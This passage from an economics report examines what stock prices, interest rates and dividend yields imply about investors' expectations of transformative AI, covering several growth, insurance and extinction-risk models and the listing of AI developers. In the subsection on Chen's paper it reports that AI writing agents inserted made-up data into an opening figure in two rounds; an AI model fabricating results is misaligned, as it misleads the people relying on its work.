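|---|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.63% | 0.39% | 4.02% |
| Moderate scenario, AI's share of output stays at 8% | 3.81% | 0.42% | 4.23% |
| Transformative scenario, share stays at 19% | 4.00% | 0.55% | 4.55% |
| Singularity scenario, share stays at 39% | 4.18% | 1.00% | 5.18% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% | 7.69% |

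The abstract's figures, a rise of about half a point in the interest rate and about 3 points in the equity premium, come from the last row. In that row, booms add about 3.7 points to expected growth, and the required return rises by the same amount, so the price does not change. Risk aversion only determines how the increase is divided between the interest rate and the premium. At a risk aversion of 1, the interest rate rises by 1.95 points and the premium by 1.72. At 6, almost all of the increase is in the premium.

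Booms raise the premium because shares pay best when investors are already rich and have less use for the money. If that added 3 points to the 8 percent discount rate, implied growth would be about 10 percent, and p* would be about 6 percent a year instead of 4. The higher p* would raise the premium again, and repeating the calculation until the premium and p* are consistent gives a p* of about 7.5 percent. If AI remains a smaller part of the economy, as in the middle three rows, the premium rises by at most 0.6 points and p* by less than half a point.

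This correction is appropriate only if the 5 percent premium in the original calculation reflects investors who do not yet expect booms. The model behind it also can't explain the existing premium. Without AI, the model produces a premium of 0.39 percent, less than a tenth of the 5 percent that Wachter and Wachter assume elsewhere. They concede that economists do not understand well how risk determines interest rates and equity premiums, and that most such models fail in some way. The model is more useful for showing that p* would be higher than for estimating how much higher.

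Wachter and Wachter also give a reason Treasury yields might rise less than the model's safe rate. Faster growth would make government debt easier to repay, so lenders would demand less compensation for the risk of default. If growth were 2 points faster for 30 years, US debt would fall from its current level of roughly 120 percent of GDP to about 65 percent. They estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in interest rates. An analyst using Treasury yields would then underestimate p* by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

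### Why a measured discount rate helps

The equation g = r − D/P holds whatever determines r. If investors who expect a boom have already pushed up the real interest rate, TIPS yields include that increase, so the analyst does not need to know θ. Cochrane calls the relationship "basically an identity". If the dividend yield stays the same while real interest rates fall, either the equity premium has risen or expected growth has fallen. Wachter and Wachter can therefore use the Gordon formula without a theory of interest rates.

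But this defence covers only the interest rate, which is the part of r that we can observe. The equity premium has to be assumed, and in the last row of the table it accounts for about six sevenths of the increase in the required return. If that is right, most of the evidence of a boom would be in the premium that the analyst assumes, and very little in the share price.

The link between growth and interest rates is also weaker in an economy that can borrow from abroad. If only one small country expected a boom, foreign savers would lend to it and keep its interest rate close to the world's. Foreign savers seem to lower rates somewhat even in the United States. Gormsen and Lazarus suggest that foreign demand for American assets helps explain why US interest rates fell more in the late 1990s and early 2000s than growth and uncertainty would predict. But a global AI boom would make people in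 most countries expect to be richer, leaving no outside savers to hold interest rates down.

AI companies can also grow much faster than consumption while they are a small part of the economy. A 4 percent yearly chance of a 2.69-fold boom adds about 6.8 percentage points a year to the average growth of the AI sector. The next table shows how much the same chance adds to the growth of the whole economy, and therefore to the interest rate under the Ramsey rule, if consumption grows in line with output and we ignore risk.

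| AI's share of output | Extra growth in consumption | Rise in the interest rate if θ = 0.5 | Rise in the interest rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 8% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 19% | 1.3 points | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 38.7% | 2.6 points | 1.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 100% | 6.8 points | 3.4 points | 13.5 points |

At AI's present size, a boom would raise the interest rate by less than half a percentage point even with a θ of 2, so the prospect of one would clearly raise the price of AI shares. At that θ, the interest rate would rise as much as dividend growth if AI made up half of the economy, and by more if AI's share were larger.

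The AI sector cannot stay small if it grows at 6.8 percent a year while the rest of the economy grows at 2.5 percent. Most of the index's value comes from dividends due after the longest TIPS mature, when AI could be a large part of the economy and interest rates much higher. The thirty-year TIPS yield would not reflect most of that increase. An analyst who applies today's yield to those later dividends therefore uses too low a discount rate and underestimates the growth implied by today's price.

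## Risk, hedging and extinction in the implied probability

Wachter and Wachter's main calculation uses an equity premium of 5 percent, as if a technological boom were an ordinary risk. But a boom could leave investors either richer or poorer. If they expected it to make them rich, they would not pay much for shares that paid out in the boom. If they expected it to put them out of work, they would pay a lot for the same shares as insurance. The probability an analyst infers from the price therefore depends on which outcome investors expect.

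### Why prices overweight bad times

An asset's price is an average of its payoffs across possible futures, weighted by each future's probability and its stochastic discount factor. This factor is the value investors place on an extra dollar in that future. Cochrane's *Financial Markets and the Real Economy* compares it to "hunger" because it is high when investors desperately want more wealth.

In a simple example, one contract pays $1 next year if a boom happens, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Investors believe a boom has a 10 percent chance of happening. Their risk aversion is 4, so an extra dollar is worth about 4 percent more to them for each 1 percent fall in their spending. For simplicity, the example ignores interest and sets the discount factor to 1 if no boom happens.

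| Effect of the boom on investors' spending | Value of an extra dollar in the boom | Price of the boom contract | Price of the no-boom contract | Risk-adjusted probability of a boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter | 3.16 | 31.6 cents | 90 cents | 26% |
| Stays the same | 1 | 10 cents | 90 cents | 10% |
| Rises by a quarter | 0.41 | 4.1 cents | 90 cents | 4.4% |

The risk-adjusted probability is the price of the boom contract divided by the sum of the two prices. Investors hold the same belief in every row, but the probability in the last column varies by a factor of six. An analyst who observed a risk-adjusted probability of 10 percent could not tell whether investors thought a boom had a 3.4 percent chance and feared it would make them poorer, or thought it had a 21 percent chance and expected it to make them richer.

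Economists usually call these probabilities "risk-neutral". Nau and McCardle (1991) interpret them as products of probabilities and marginal utilities (the value of an extra dollar), and regard a person's probabilities and utilities as inseparable. Ross, in *The Recovery Theorem*, explains that recovering investors' beliefs requires knowing the risk adjustment, which nobody can observe directly. Ross proposes calculating it from option prices, but this method gives the wrong beliefs if an event permanently changes people's consumption, as a technological boom would.

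The same problem arises in the Gordon formula. Let m be the value of an extra dollar just after a boom compared with just before, and let r include only the reward for ordinary risks. With recurring booms, the formula becomes roughly

P/D = 1/(r − g₀ − p × m × (J − 1)).

The price determines only the product of p, m and J − 1. The earlier example of recurring 2.69-fold booms, which gave a probability of 1.7 percent a year at a discount rate of 6 percent, implicitly set m to 1. If a boom would cut investors' spending by a quarter, m is 3.16 and the same price implies a probability of 0.55 percent a year, or about one boom every 180 years. If a boom would raise their spending by a quarter, the same price implies 4.2 percent a year, or about one boom every 24 years.

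Wachter and Wachter assume that investors gain from an AI boom. When AI is the whole economy in their model, a boom nearly doubles consumption, and at a risk aversion of 3 an extra dollar is then worth about a seventh as much to them as before. In their moderate scenario, consumption rises by only about 5 percent, and an extra dollar loses about 15 percent of its value.

### AI shares as insurance

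Chen models the opposite case. A typical household owns listed shares but also depends on other income, mainly wages. A separate group, the AI owners, holds private AI capital such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that have not yet listed. The household cannot buy these stakes, so it can share in the owners' gains only through listed AI shares.

Each year, a sudden leap in AI, which Chen calls a singularity, occurs with probability p. When one occurs, total consumption rises by half, but the household's share of it halves, so the household's consumption falls to 75 percent of its previous level. Listed AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the first leap and 32 percent afterwards. Since total dividends also grow by half, AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level and other dividends to 1.2 times.

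The price-dividend ratio for either kind of share is

P/D = A/(1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × m × Γ].

A is the amount the household would pay today for next year's dividend if this year's dividend were $1. The following year's dividend is worth about A², and so on, so the sum is a geometric series like the one that produces the Gordon formula. The table lists the meaning of each part.

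| Part of the formula | Meaning | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| β | How much the household values next year's enjoyment compared with this year's | 0.96 |
| (1 + g)^(1−γ) | Normal growth g raises dividends but also makes the household richer, so it values each dollar less. Risk aversion γ determines how much less | 0.94, with g = 2% and γ = 4 |
| 1 − p | Chance that no singularity happens this year | Varies |
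| p(1 − ξ) | Chance of a singularity that humanity survives, where ξ is the chance that a singularity causes extinction | Varies |
| m | Value of an extra dollar to the household after a singularity, compared with before | 0.75⁻⁴ = 3.16 |
| Γ | Growth in dividends caused by a singularity | 3.2 for AI shares, 1.2 for others |

If singularities are impossible, A is 0.905 and all shares trade at 9.5 times dividends. The next table shows Chen's results when singularities are possible.

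| Chance of a singularity per year | Extinction risk in a singularity | P/D of AI shares | P/D of other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At a 1 percent chance of a singularity each year, AI shares trade at twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares. Chen computed these figures by following the model through successive singularities, because the formula above is only an approximation for AI shares. It assumes that every singularity would multiply AI dividends by 3.2, but once AI companies pay 32 percent of all dividends, that percentage has less room to grow. At a 1 percent chance, the formula gives a price of 76 times dividends, whereas the full calculation gives 26.5. The earlier limit of 1.2 percent a year also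 comes from the formula. The full calculation gives a finite price up to about 2.8 percent.

Most of the high price comes from the demand for insurance. If a singularity left the household's consumption unchanged, a 1 percent chance of one would make AI shares worth about 11.8 times dividends, solely because dividends would grow faster. If the household shared equally in the gains, the shares would be worth about 9.1 times dividends, less than if singularities were impossible. An analyst who ignored the insurance motive would need a probability of a little over 5 percent a year to explain a price-dividend ratio of 26.5.

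Expected government policy has a similar effect. Chen considers a tax on AI owners whose proceeds go to the household, after some are wasted. With a 30 percent tax, the household's consumption would rise by about 10 percent in a singularity instead of falling by 25 percent, and a 1 percent chance of a singularity would support a price of only about 10.6 times dividends. AI shares could therefore lose more than half their value because investors came to expect redistribution, even if they thought a singularity was just as likely as before.

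It is uncertain how well this model fits real investors. As evidence for it, Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that the Nasdaq includes many non-AI companies and that some of the difference reflects earnings growth. The model also produces share prices far below real ones. Its highest price-dividend ratio is 26.5, while the S&P 500 trades at 94 times dividends. The model's prices are low because a risk aversion of 4 also means a strong preference for even spending over time, so without singularities its real interest rate would be almost 13 percent. The ratio of AI share prices to other share prices is more informative than either price alone.

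The assumption that shareholders lose may also be wrong, because people who own many shares could gain from AI even if most workers lost. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, discuss Maresca's model, in which AI may shift wealth towards people who hold risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may then become poorer while shareholders become richer. In that case, the risk adjustments in bond prices and share prices would have opposite signs.

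### A paper written by AI agents

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, used AI agents to write most of the paper, giving them a specification of about a page and a half and 25 tests. Some agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Code, planned and wrote the paper, and others tested it. If any test failed, the process began again. Chen started from the best of several drafts, stopped after 36 rounds with two tests still failing, and edited the final version by hand.

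Chen writes in a preface that the agents could produce a mostly complete paper in about five rounds but struggled with judgment. They omitted several relevant studies and needed detailed guidance to turn a good referee report into a coherent revision. According to an appendix, the test agents found made-up data in the opening figure in the first round and again in the fourth.

Some of the errors were mathematical. Proposition 3 concerns a household that blocks AI development because it cannot insure against losing from it, even though it is more likely to gain. The proposition is wrong as written because Chen's specification should have left out extinction risk in that part of the paper, and the test agents did not notice. The agents also set consumption to zero after extinction, which would make an extra dollar infinitely valuable even though nobody would be left to want it. It makes more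 sense to leave consumption after extinction undefined.

A later passage contains another mistake. It considers a singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its former level, and it attributes the resulting infinite price to a 160,000-fold increase in the value of an extra dollar. The household's consumption only halves, so the increase is 16-fold. The price is infinite either way. The main pricing results are sound, and solving the model again at a 1 percent chance reproduces the ratios of 26.5 and 13.3.

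### Extinction in the formula

Shares are worth nothing if humanity dies out. Let h be the chance of extinction each year. A share then has to earn enough in the years when people survive to make up for the chance of losing everything, so

P(1 + r) = (1 − h)[D + (1 + g)P].

For small values of h and g, this is approximately

P/D = 1/(r + h − g).

Extinction risk has the same effect on the price as a higher discount rate. At a given price and discount rate r, an extinction risk h of 1 percent raises implied growth by one percentage point. An analyst who sees only the price cannot tell whether investors expect high growth or a low risk of extinction.

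When shares are expensive relative to dividends, even a small extinction risk can greatly reduce their value. If investors in an index at 94 times dividends had ignored extinction and then began to expect a 0.1 percent chance each year, or about 3 percent over thirty years, the index would lose about 9 percent of its value, assuming r and g stayed the same. A 1 percent chance each year would cut its value by almost half.

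The discount rate r may already include extinction risk. Government bonds would also be worthless after extinction, so lenders who feared it would demand a higher interest rate. A TIPS yield of 2.7 percent could reflect no extinction risk, or it could be a 1.7 percent return plus 1 percent to compensate for the risk. Wachter and Wachter start from the TIPS yield, so adding the extinction rate h to their discount rate would count the risk twice. The growth rate they infer is the one investors expect as long as humanity survives.

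By the same reasoning, if a fraction ξ of booms cause extinction, an analyst who uses bond yields can infer only p(1 − ξ), the chance of a boom that people survive. In the earlier example this is 1.7 percent a year. The total chance of a boom would be 1.9 percent if a tenth of booms cause extinction and 3.5 percent if half do, but the share price would be the same in each case.

In Chen's table, a 1 percent chance of a singularity with a 20 percent extinction risk gives nearly the same prices as a 0.8 percent chance with no extinction risk. In both cases the chance of a singularity that people survive is 0.8 percent, and AI shares trade at 1.7 times the ratio of other shares.

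The formula assumes that people who fear extinction save less. Oman Observer's *Pricing existential risk* discusses a note in which Peter Berezin, the chief strategist at BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10 percent and still advised investors to "stay bullish on stocks". He reasoned that every other asset would fall too. The advice is sound for someone choosing between shares and bonds, but that person could also spend the money now. If all investors believed Berezin's estimate and acted on it, share prices should fall by about 10 percent. Professional fund managers have little reason to act on such a belief, since their clients decide how much to spend and no one could reward a manager for correctly predicting extinction.

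### Disasters that people survive

A catastrophe that leaves survivors affects prices differently from extinction. Barro, in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, used events such as the Great Depression and the two world wars to estimate how often economies collapse. He argued that the possibility of such disasters explains why the equity premium is high and safe interest rates are low. Investors accept a low return on safe bonds because the bonds still pay after a collapse, when survivors badly need the money.

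With risk aversion of 4, a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by 30 percent would lower the safe interest rate by about 3 percentage points, because an extra dollar would be worth about four times as much after the disaster. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would instead raise the rate by about 1 point. Investors who worried about both kinds of AI catastrophe could therefore raise or lower interest rates.

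### The objection about unaligned AI

Chow and colleagues use extinction risk to argue against forecasting AI from share prices. They define aligned AI as AI that acts in line with human values and raises global growth above 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as AI that causes extinction. Companies can earn large profits only if AI is aligned. Expectations of aligned AI may raise share prices, but expectations of unaligned AI lower them, and share prices reflect only the net effect.

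The dividend gains from a boom and the risk of extinction can cancel exactly. If a boom multiplies dividends by 2.69 but has a 63 percent chance of causing extinction, the average dividend after the boom is the same as before. With r fixed, investors would pay no more for shares than if booms were impossible, so an analyst might conclude that they did not expect transformative AI.

Few people who study the question consider extinction that likely. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. At 10 percent, the correction to the boom probability is small compared with the uncertainty about the equity premium. The objection is most serious for analysts who use low share prices as evidence that investors do not expect transformative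 AI.

Chow and colleagues prefer real interest rates, which would rise if people expected AI to cause either rapid growth or extinction, because both prospects make people save less. Interest rates are therefore a better guide to whether investors expect a dramatic change, but they make it harder to tell which kind. If the Ramsey rule holds with a ρ of 1 percent and a θ of 1, a real interest rate of 4 percent could reflect expected growth of 3 percent and no extinction risk, or growth of 1 percent and a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction.

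### Why extinction and abundance look alike

Economists normally assume that the stochastic discount factor is always above zero, because otherwise someone could get a chance of a payment for free. Andrews and Farboodi describe two futures in which it might be exactly zero. In one, everyone is dead, so nobody values a payment. In the other, AI has made goods so plentiful that everyone can have whatever they want, so nobody needs an extra dollar.

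The model includes a date, T, after which the assets people own no longer affect their well-being. An asset's price depends on its payoffs up to T and on how likely T is to arrive before each payoff. Whether T brings catastrophe or something close to paradise makes no difference to the price. The h in the formula is therefore the yearly chance that money stops mattering for either reason. Investors who became confident that AI would end scarcity could push share prices down, and an analyst would read this as lower expected growth.

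The argument is strongest for bonds, whose payments are fixed. Dividends might grow greatly as scarcity disappears, so the value of a share depends on whether dividends rise faster than the value of a dollar falls. If a boom multiplied consumption and dividends by 100, an extra dollar would be worth a ten-thousandth as much at a risk aversion of 2. The larger dividends would then be worth a hundredth of what they were before, so shares would be worth almost as little as under extinction. At a risk aversion of 1, the two effects would cancel, and at 0.5 the dividends would be worth ten times as much as before. Abundance therefore resembles extinction in share prices only if risk aversion is above 1 or money becomes worthless.

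Andrews and Farboodi also show how to remove this ambiguity from some comparisons. If two assets pay out on the same date, the chance that money will be worthless by then lowers both prices by the same proportion, so the ratio of the prices depends only on futures in which money still matters. They apply this test to ordinary Treasuries and TIPS around AI model releases, and find that changes in the chance of extinction or abundance cannot fully explain the movements in yields.

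Subtracting the dividend yield from a discount rate based on TIPS removes extinction risk from the growth estimate because the risk raises both. The risk cancels fully only if the bonds and dividends cover the same years, but most of the index's value comes from dividends due after the longest TIPS mature. If investors think AI is more likely to cause extinction in the 2060s than in the 2040s, today's TIPS yields understate the risk to those later dividends, and the growth rate inferred from the share price is too low.

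## Whose profits the index measures

The S&P 500's implied growth rate is the growth of dividends per share at the companies in the index. Forecasters of transformative AI mostly care about the output of the whole economy, which can grow at a very different rate for decades. A boom could raise output while most of the gains go to private companies, companies not yet founded, workers, consumers or the state. Profits could also grow without a boom if companies took a larger share of existing output.

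### Dividends and national output

If companies pay out a constant fraction of their profits, growth in dividends per share is roughly

output growth + growth in the profit share − dilution + foreign earnings.

The profit share is the fraction of national output that companies earn as profit. Dividend growth depends on the share's proportional growth, so a rise from 12 to 12.6 percent of output adds 5 percentage points to dividend growth that year. Dilution is the profit growth that goes to new companies and newly issued shares instead of existing ones. The last term is the extra growth companies get when their foreign profits grow faster than their domestic profits.

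Dilution has been large. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that share prices and dividends grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy during the twentieth century. Much of an economy's growth comes from new companies, which existing shareholders do not own. When a new company joins an index, a fund that tracks the index has to sell some of its other holdings to buy the new shares at the market price, so it misses the company's earlier gains. *Earnings Growth* also shows that, in many countries, companies almost always issued more shares than they bought back. Companies in the S&P 500 now buy back more than they issue, as the earlier buyback arithmetic showed, so dilution may currently be smaller.

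The next table shows how dividends could grow by 7 percent a year while output grows by only 3 percent. It uses the twentieth century's rate of dilution. The other figures are illustrative.

| Source of growth | While the profit share rises | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 3% |
| Profit share | +5% | 0 |
| Dilution | −2% | −2% |
| Foreign earnings | +1% | +1% |
| Dividends per share | 7% | 2% |

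If profits start at 12 percent of output, they reach about 24 percent after 14 years. After 43 years they would be nearly all of national output and leave almost nothing for wages, so their 7 percent growth has to end before then.

This limit makes it hard for a rising profit share alone to explain the price of the S&P 500. At a discount rate of 8 percent, an index whose dividends grow by 7 percent for 14 years and 2 percent afterwards is worth about 27 times its dividends. If the rapid growth lasted 43 years, the multiple would be about 44, less than half the actual 94. A discount rate of 4 percent would raise the 14-year multiple to about 91, but would leave an equity premium of only 1.3 percentage points over the 2.7 percent TIPS yield.

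Implied dividend growth can also understate output growth. If the profit share stays constant, foreign earnings add nothing, and dilution lowers per-share growth by 2 percentage points a year, output must grow 9 percent a year for dividends per share to grow 7 percent. Output could therefore grow faster than the discount rate for a long time, even though the Gordon formula requires dividends per share to grow more slowly than that rate.

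### When shareholders gain at others' expense

Changes in the profit share have moved share prices before. The real value of corporate equity per person rose by 7.2 percent a year between 1989 and 2017, and *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) attributes 40 percent of the increase to shareholders receiving a larger share of income, mainly at the expense of workers. Economic growth explains only 25 percent, and lower interest rates and a lower reward for risk explain the rest. Between 1952 and 1988 equity grew only a third as much, and economic growth accounted for more than all of that increase. The larger gains after 1989 were not a sign of faster output growth, because the economy was slowing down.

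Profit margins are already historically wide, and investors are paying high multiples of profits. According to Haver Analytics, American corporate equity is worth about two and a half times GDP, whereas for half a century after the Second World War it was never worth more than GDP. AI that replaced workers could push margins well beyond their old range, though past experience suggests they have little room to grow.

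In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI companies receive all of the sector's output minus what they invest, with no separate wage bill. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that "they grab the profits and we all just pay them money", and said she hoped the gains would be more evenly spread in reality. Paying workers a constant share of output would not change the estimated boom probability, since dividends would still grow as fast as output. The estimate would be too high if AI companies kept a growing share of output, and too low if their share shrank. The 7 percent long-run growth rate that Wachter and Wachter report is for the AI sector, and GDP growth approaches it only as AI's share of the economy approaches 100 percent.

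### Profits that never reach shareholders

Two of the four objections that Chow and colleagues raise against forecasting AI from share prices concern who would receive the profits. The first is that the companies that develop transformative AI may not get to keep the profits. When they wrote in 2023, OpenAI had committed to capping its investors' profits. Other developers might sign a "windfall clause", a promise to donate profits above some threshold. A government might also nationalise a successful developer, or try to, so that more people would benefit.

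If shareholders expect to keep only a fraction k of the extra dividends from a boom, the price determines only the product p × k × (J − 1), where p is the boom probability and J the boom size. Wachter and Wachter's long-run probability of about 4 percent a year assumes that k is 1. If shareholders expected to keep half of the gains, the same price would imply a probability of about 8 percent. The underestimate is probably largest for the most transformative booms, since governments would have the strongest reasons to intervene in those.

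Such worries have not stopped investors from paying a lot for AI developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to consider a public purpose as well as profit. A trust elects four of its seven directors, and public shareholders cannot outvote the trust. Those shareholders still paid a price in November 2026 that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including all potential shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, they must expect to keep a good part of the profits.

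Chow and colleagues also object that the public may be unable to buy shares in the company that succeeds. They wrote that if investors expected transformative AI to come from OpenAI, this would not necessarily show up in any index of listed shares. The objection is now somewhat weaker because several developers have since listed.

| AI developer | Can the public buy its shares? | Is it in the S&P 500? |
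|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 | No, and not before June 2027 |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | No, and it may face a similar wait |
| OpenAI | No, it plans to list in the first half of 2027 | No |

Newly listed companies generally have to wait twelve months to join the S&P 500 (Hindustan Times, *S&P 500 investors face new risks*). OpenAI had been expected to list before 2027, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the moment "ill-advised" (Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December, OpenAI had also cut the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion because they had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes (2026), *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

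Wachter and Wachter's calculation therefore leaves out three of the best-known developers, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Counting Anthropic at its offer price and OpenAI at its target, the three are worth about $4.75 trillion, or 8 percent of the value of the S&P 500 in early 2026. SpaceX accounts for about $2 trillion of that, although this includes its rockets and satellites. Much of the total value is recent. In October 2025 ten AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were together worth $1 trillion (Fortune (2025)), less than Anthropic alone was worth thirteen months later.

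Owners of the S&P 500 did receive some of this gain. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and the two stakes together make up over 0.3 percent of the index's value. Companies in the index also earn money by supplying the developers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Wachter and Wachter base part of their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending on capacity that Amazon has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. An unlisted developer's success can therefore raise the index before the developer joins it, but only through the gains that go to its suppliers and investors in the index.

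An analyst could switch to an index that admits new companies faster. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, less than a month after listing, under rules that Nasdaq had changed in May (MoneySense, *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?*). Anthropic could join the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, on 11 December and the Nasdaq-100 ten days later (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*). However, if the new companies pay no dividends, the index's implied growth rises on the day they join, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI, which makes comparisons over time harder.

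### Goldman Sachs's comparison of market value and economic gains

In November 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang compared the rise in AI companies' market value with the profits that AI could plausibly bring, rather than inferring growth from a yield (Lichtenberg 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*).

The analysts relied on estimates that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, eventually raising GDP and company earnings by about 15 percent. They put the present value of the extra income for owners of capital at $8 trillion, though it could range from $5 trillion to $19 trillion depending on how fast companies adopt AI and how much productivity improves.

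For the market side, they added up the gains since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for companies involved in the AI boom, mainly chip makers and the large cloud companies. Including almost $1 trillion for the three largest private AI developers, the total was just over $19 trillion.

The $19 trillion is the total gain in market value, though the headline of Lichtenberg's article describes all of it as running ahead of AI's economic impact so far. The gain exceeded the baseline estimate by about $11 trillion and was about equal to the most optimistic estimate.

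A simple calculation roughly reproduces the baseline. US output was about $30 trillion in 2025, so a 15 percent increase is worth $4.5 trillion a year. If a third of that goes to owners of capital, they receive an extra $1.5 trillion a year. If this income builds up evenly over ten years and then stays constant, its first fifteen years are worth about $8 trillion at a discount rate of 7 percent.

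According to investingLive (2025), Goldman's figure covers AI income over the next 10 to 15 years, but a share price also reflects dividends from later years. If the extra $1.5 trillion in the rough calculation continued forever instead of stopping after fifteen years, its present value would be about $16 trillion rather than $8 trillion, so the comparison probably overstates how far prices had run ahead.

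The gap has since widened. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (July 2026) put the rise in market value at about $27 trillion and the baseline estimate at about $9 trillion. Wilson and Chang cautioned that some of the increase came from the companies' other businesses, especially at the cloud companies. They thought more optimistic assumptions could still justify the rest, most plausibly if AI companies captured an unusually large share of total profits.

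According to a separate investingLive report on the estimate, their baseline also leaves out breakthroughs towards artificial general intelligence, profits from abroad and entirely new sources of profit. This matters to forecasters of transformative AI because investors may have priced in some of what the baseline omits. Suppose investors believed that AI would be worth either the baseline $9 trillion or ten times as much. They would pay $27 trillion if they gave the larger outcome a 22 percent chance. If the larger outcome were worth only five times the baseline, they would have to give it a 50 percent chance. The gap between $9 trillion and $27 trillion could equally mean that investors had paid too much.

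Wilson and Chang gave two reasons to suspect that investors are overpaying. The first, which they call the "fallacy of aggregation", is that investors see that one company could earn enormous profits from AI and then price every potential winner as if it will. The combined value of chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers can then exceed the profits they could earn together.

Anthropic's accounts show how closely these hopes depend on each other. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Its purchases and leases due within twelve months come to $69.8 billion. Suppliers can count on that money only if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it. An investor who values the suppliers by assuming that AI developers will keep spending freely, and values the developers by assuming that computing will become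 a small part of their costs, counts some of the same profit twice.

The second reason is the "fallacy of extrapolation", in which investors treat a temporary rise in profits as permanent. In their July update, Wilson and Chang warned of an "earnings bubble", because the investment boom generates many of the profits that justify current prices. The Gordon formula is poorly suited to detecting such a bubble. If prices and dividends both doubled during a spending boom, the yield and the implied growth rate would stay the same, even though investors would have to believe that the higher dividends would last to justify the new prices.

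### Companies, sectors and comparisons

The share price of a single AI company, like its capital spending, reflects the customers it might take from rivals as well as expectations about AI, so it may not measure those expectations more directly than an index full of banks and supermarkets. Many of the most relevant companies also pay no dividend, so analysts have to forecast when dividends will begin and how large they will be, and their forecasts can differ widely. Early estimates for Anthropic ranged from a fair value of $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research.

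A sector index is less affected by shifts in market share than a single company's share price, since one AI company's gain is often another's loss. The analyst still has to decide which companies to include. Cloud companies earn much of their money from businesses other than AI, and people are more likely to call a company "AI-related" after its share price has risen. An index of companies that got the label this way will show large gains even if investors have not become more optimistic about AI in general.

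A comparison between AI shares and other shares has a stronger justification, because it can remove the discount rate. If both groups have the same discount rate, subtracting the Gordon formula for one group from the formula for the other leaves

difference in growth = yield of other shares − yield of AI shares.

If AI shares yield 0.5 percent and other shares 2 percent, investors expect AI dividends to grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster, whatever the discount rate. If normal growth is the same for both groups and only AI companies benefit from booms, a boom size of 2.69 implies a boom probability of 0.9 percent a year.

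But the assumption of equal discount rates is hard to defend. If investors require a return 2 percentage points higher on AI shares because they are riskier, the difference in growth becomes 3.5 points and the implied probability 2.1 percent a year. If they accept a lower return because AI shares hedge against losing their jobs, as discussed in the previous section, the implied probability falls below 0.9 percent.

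Comparing the expected dividend growth of AI companies with that of other companies cannot distinguish growth from redistribution. Suppose AI companies pay a fifth of all dividends, and investors expect theirs to grow by 3.2 percent a year and everyone else's by 1.7 percent. The difference is 1.5 points, yet total dividends initially grow by 2 percent, the same as without AI. This could happen if AI companies took profits from publishers, software firms and call centres. The index would show no sign of a boom, which would be correct as a forecast of output.

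*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests a related test, comparing companies whose products AI would make more valuable with companies whose products it would replace. If investors expected transformative AI to go well, the prices of the two groups should move apart. The paper found that prices looked "pretty normal" in 2023. Goldman's $27 trillion suggests that they have since diverged, but this could also happen if investors expected AI to change who earns the profits without speeding up growth.

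Other assets may gain more than shares. Chow and colleagues note that land and commodities could become far more valuable if AI can replace workers but not physical resources. Companies would then pay part of the gains to landowners as rent. But higher interest rates and the risk of extinction would push land prices down, so land prices are no easier to interpret than share prices.

A broad index that includes the newly listed AI developers is the best of these choices for forecasting national output, because gains that one member takes from another cancel out. Comparing AI shares with other shares is more useful for tracking monthly changes in expectations, because the difference between their discount rates is less likely to move over such a short period.

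## Growth implied by prices in earlier technology booms

An analyst at the stock market peak of 1929 or 2000 could have used the Gordon formula to work backwards from prices, as Wachter and Wachter did in 2026. New technologies were behind both booms, including cars, radio and electric factories in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. We can check the growth that prices implied against the dividends companies went on to pay.

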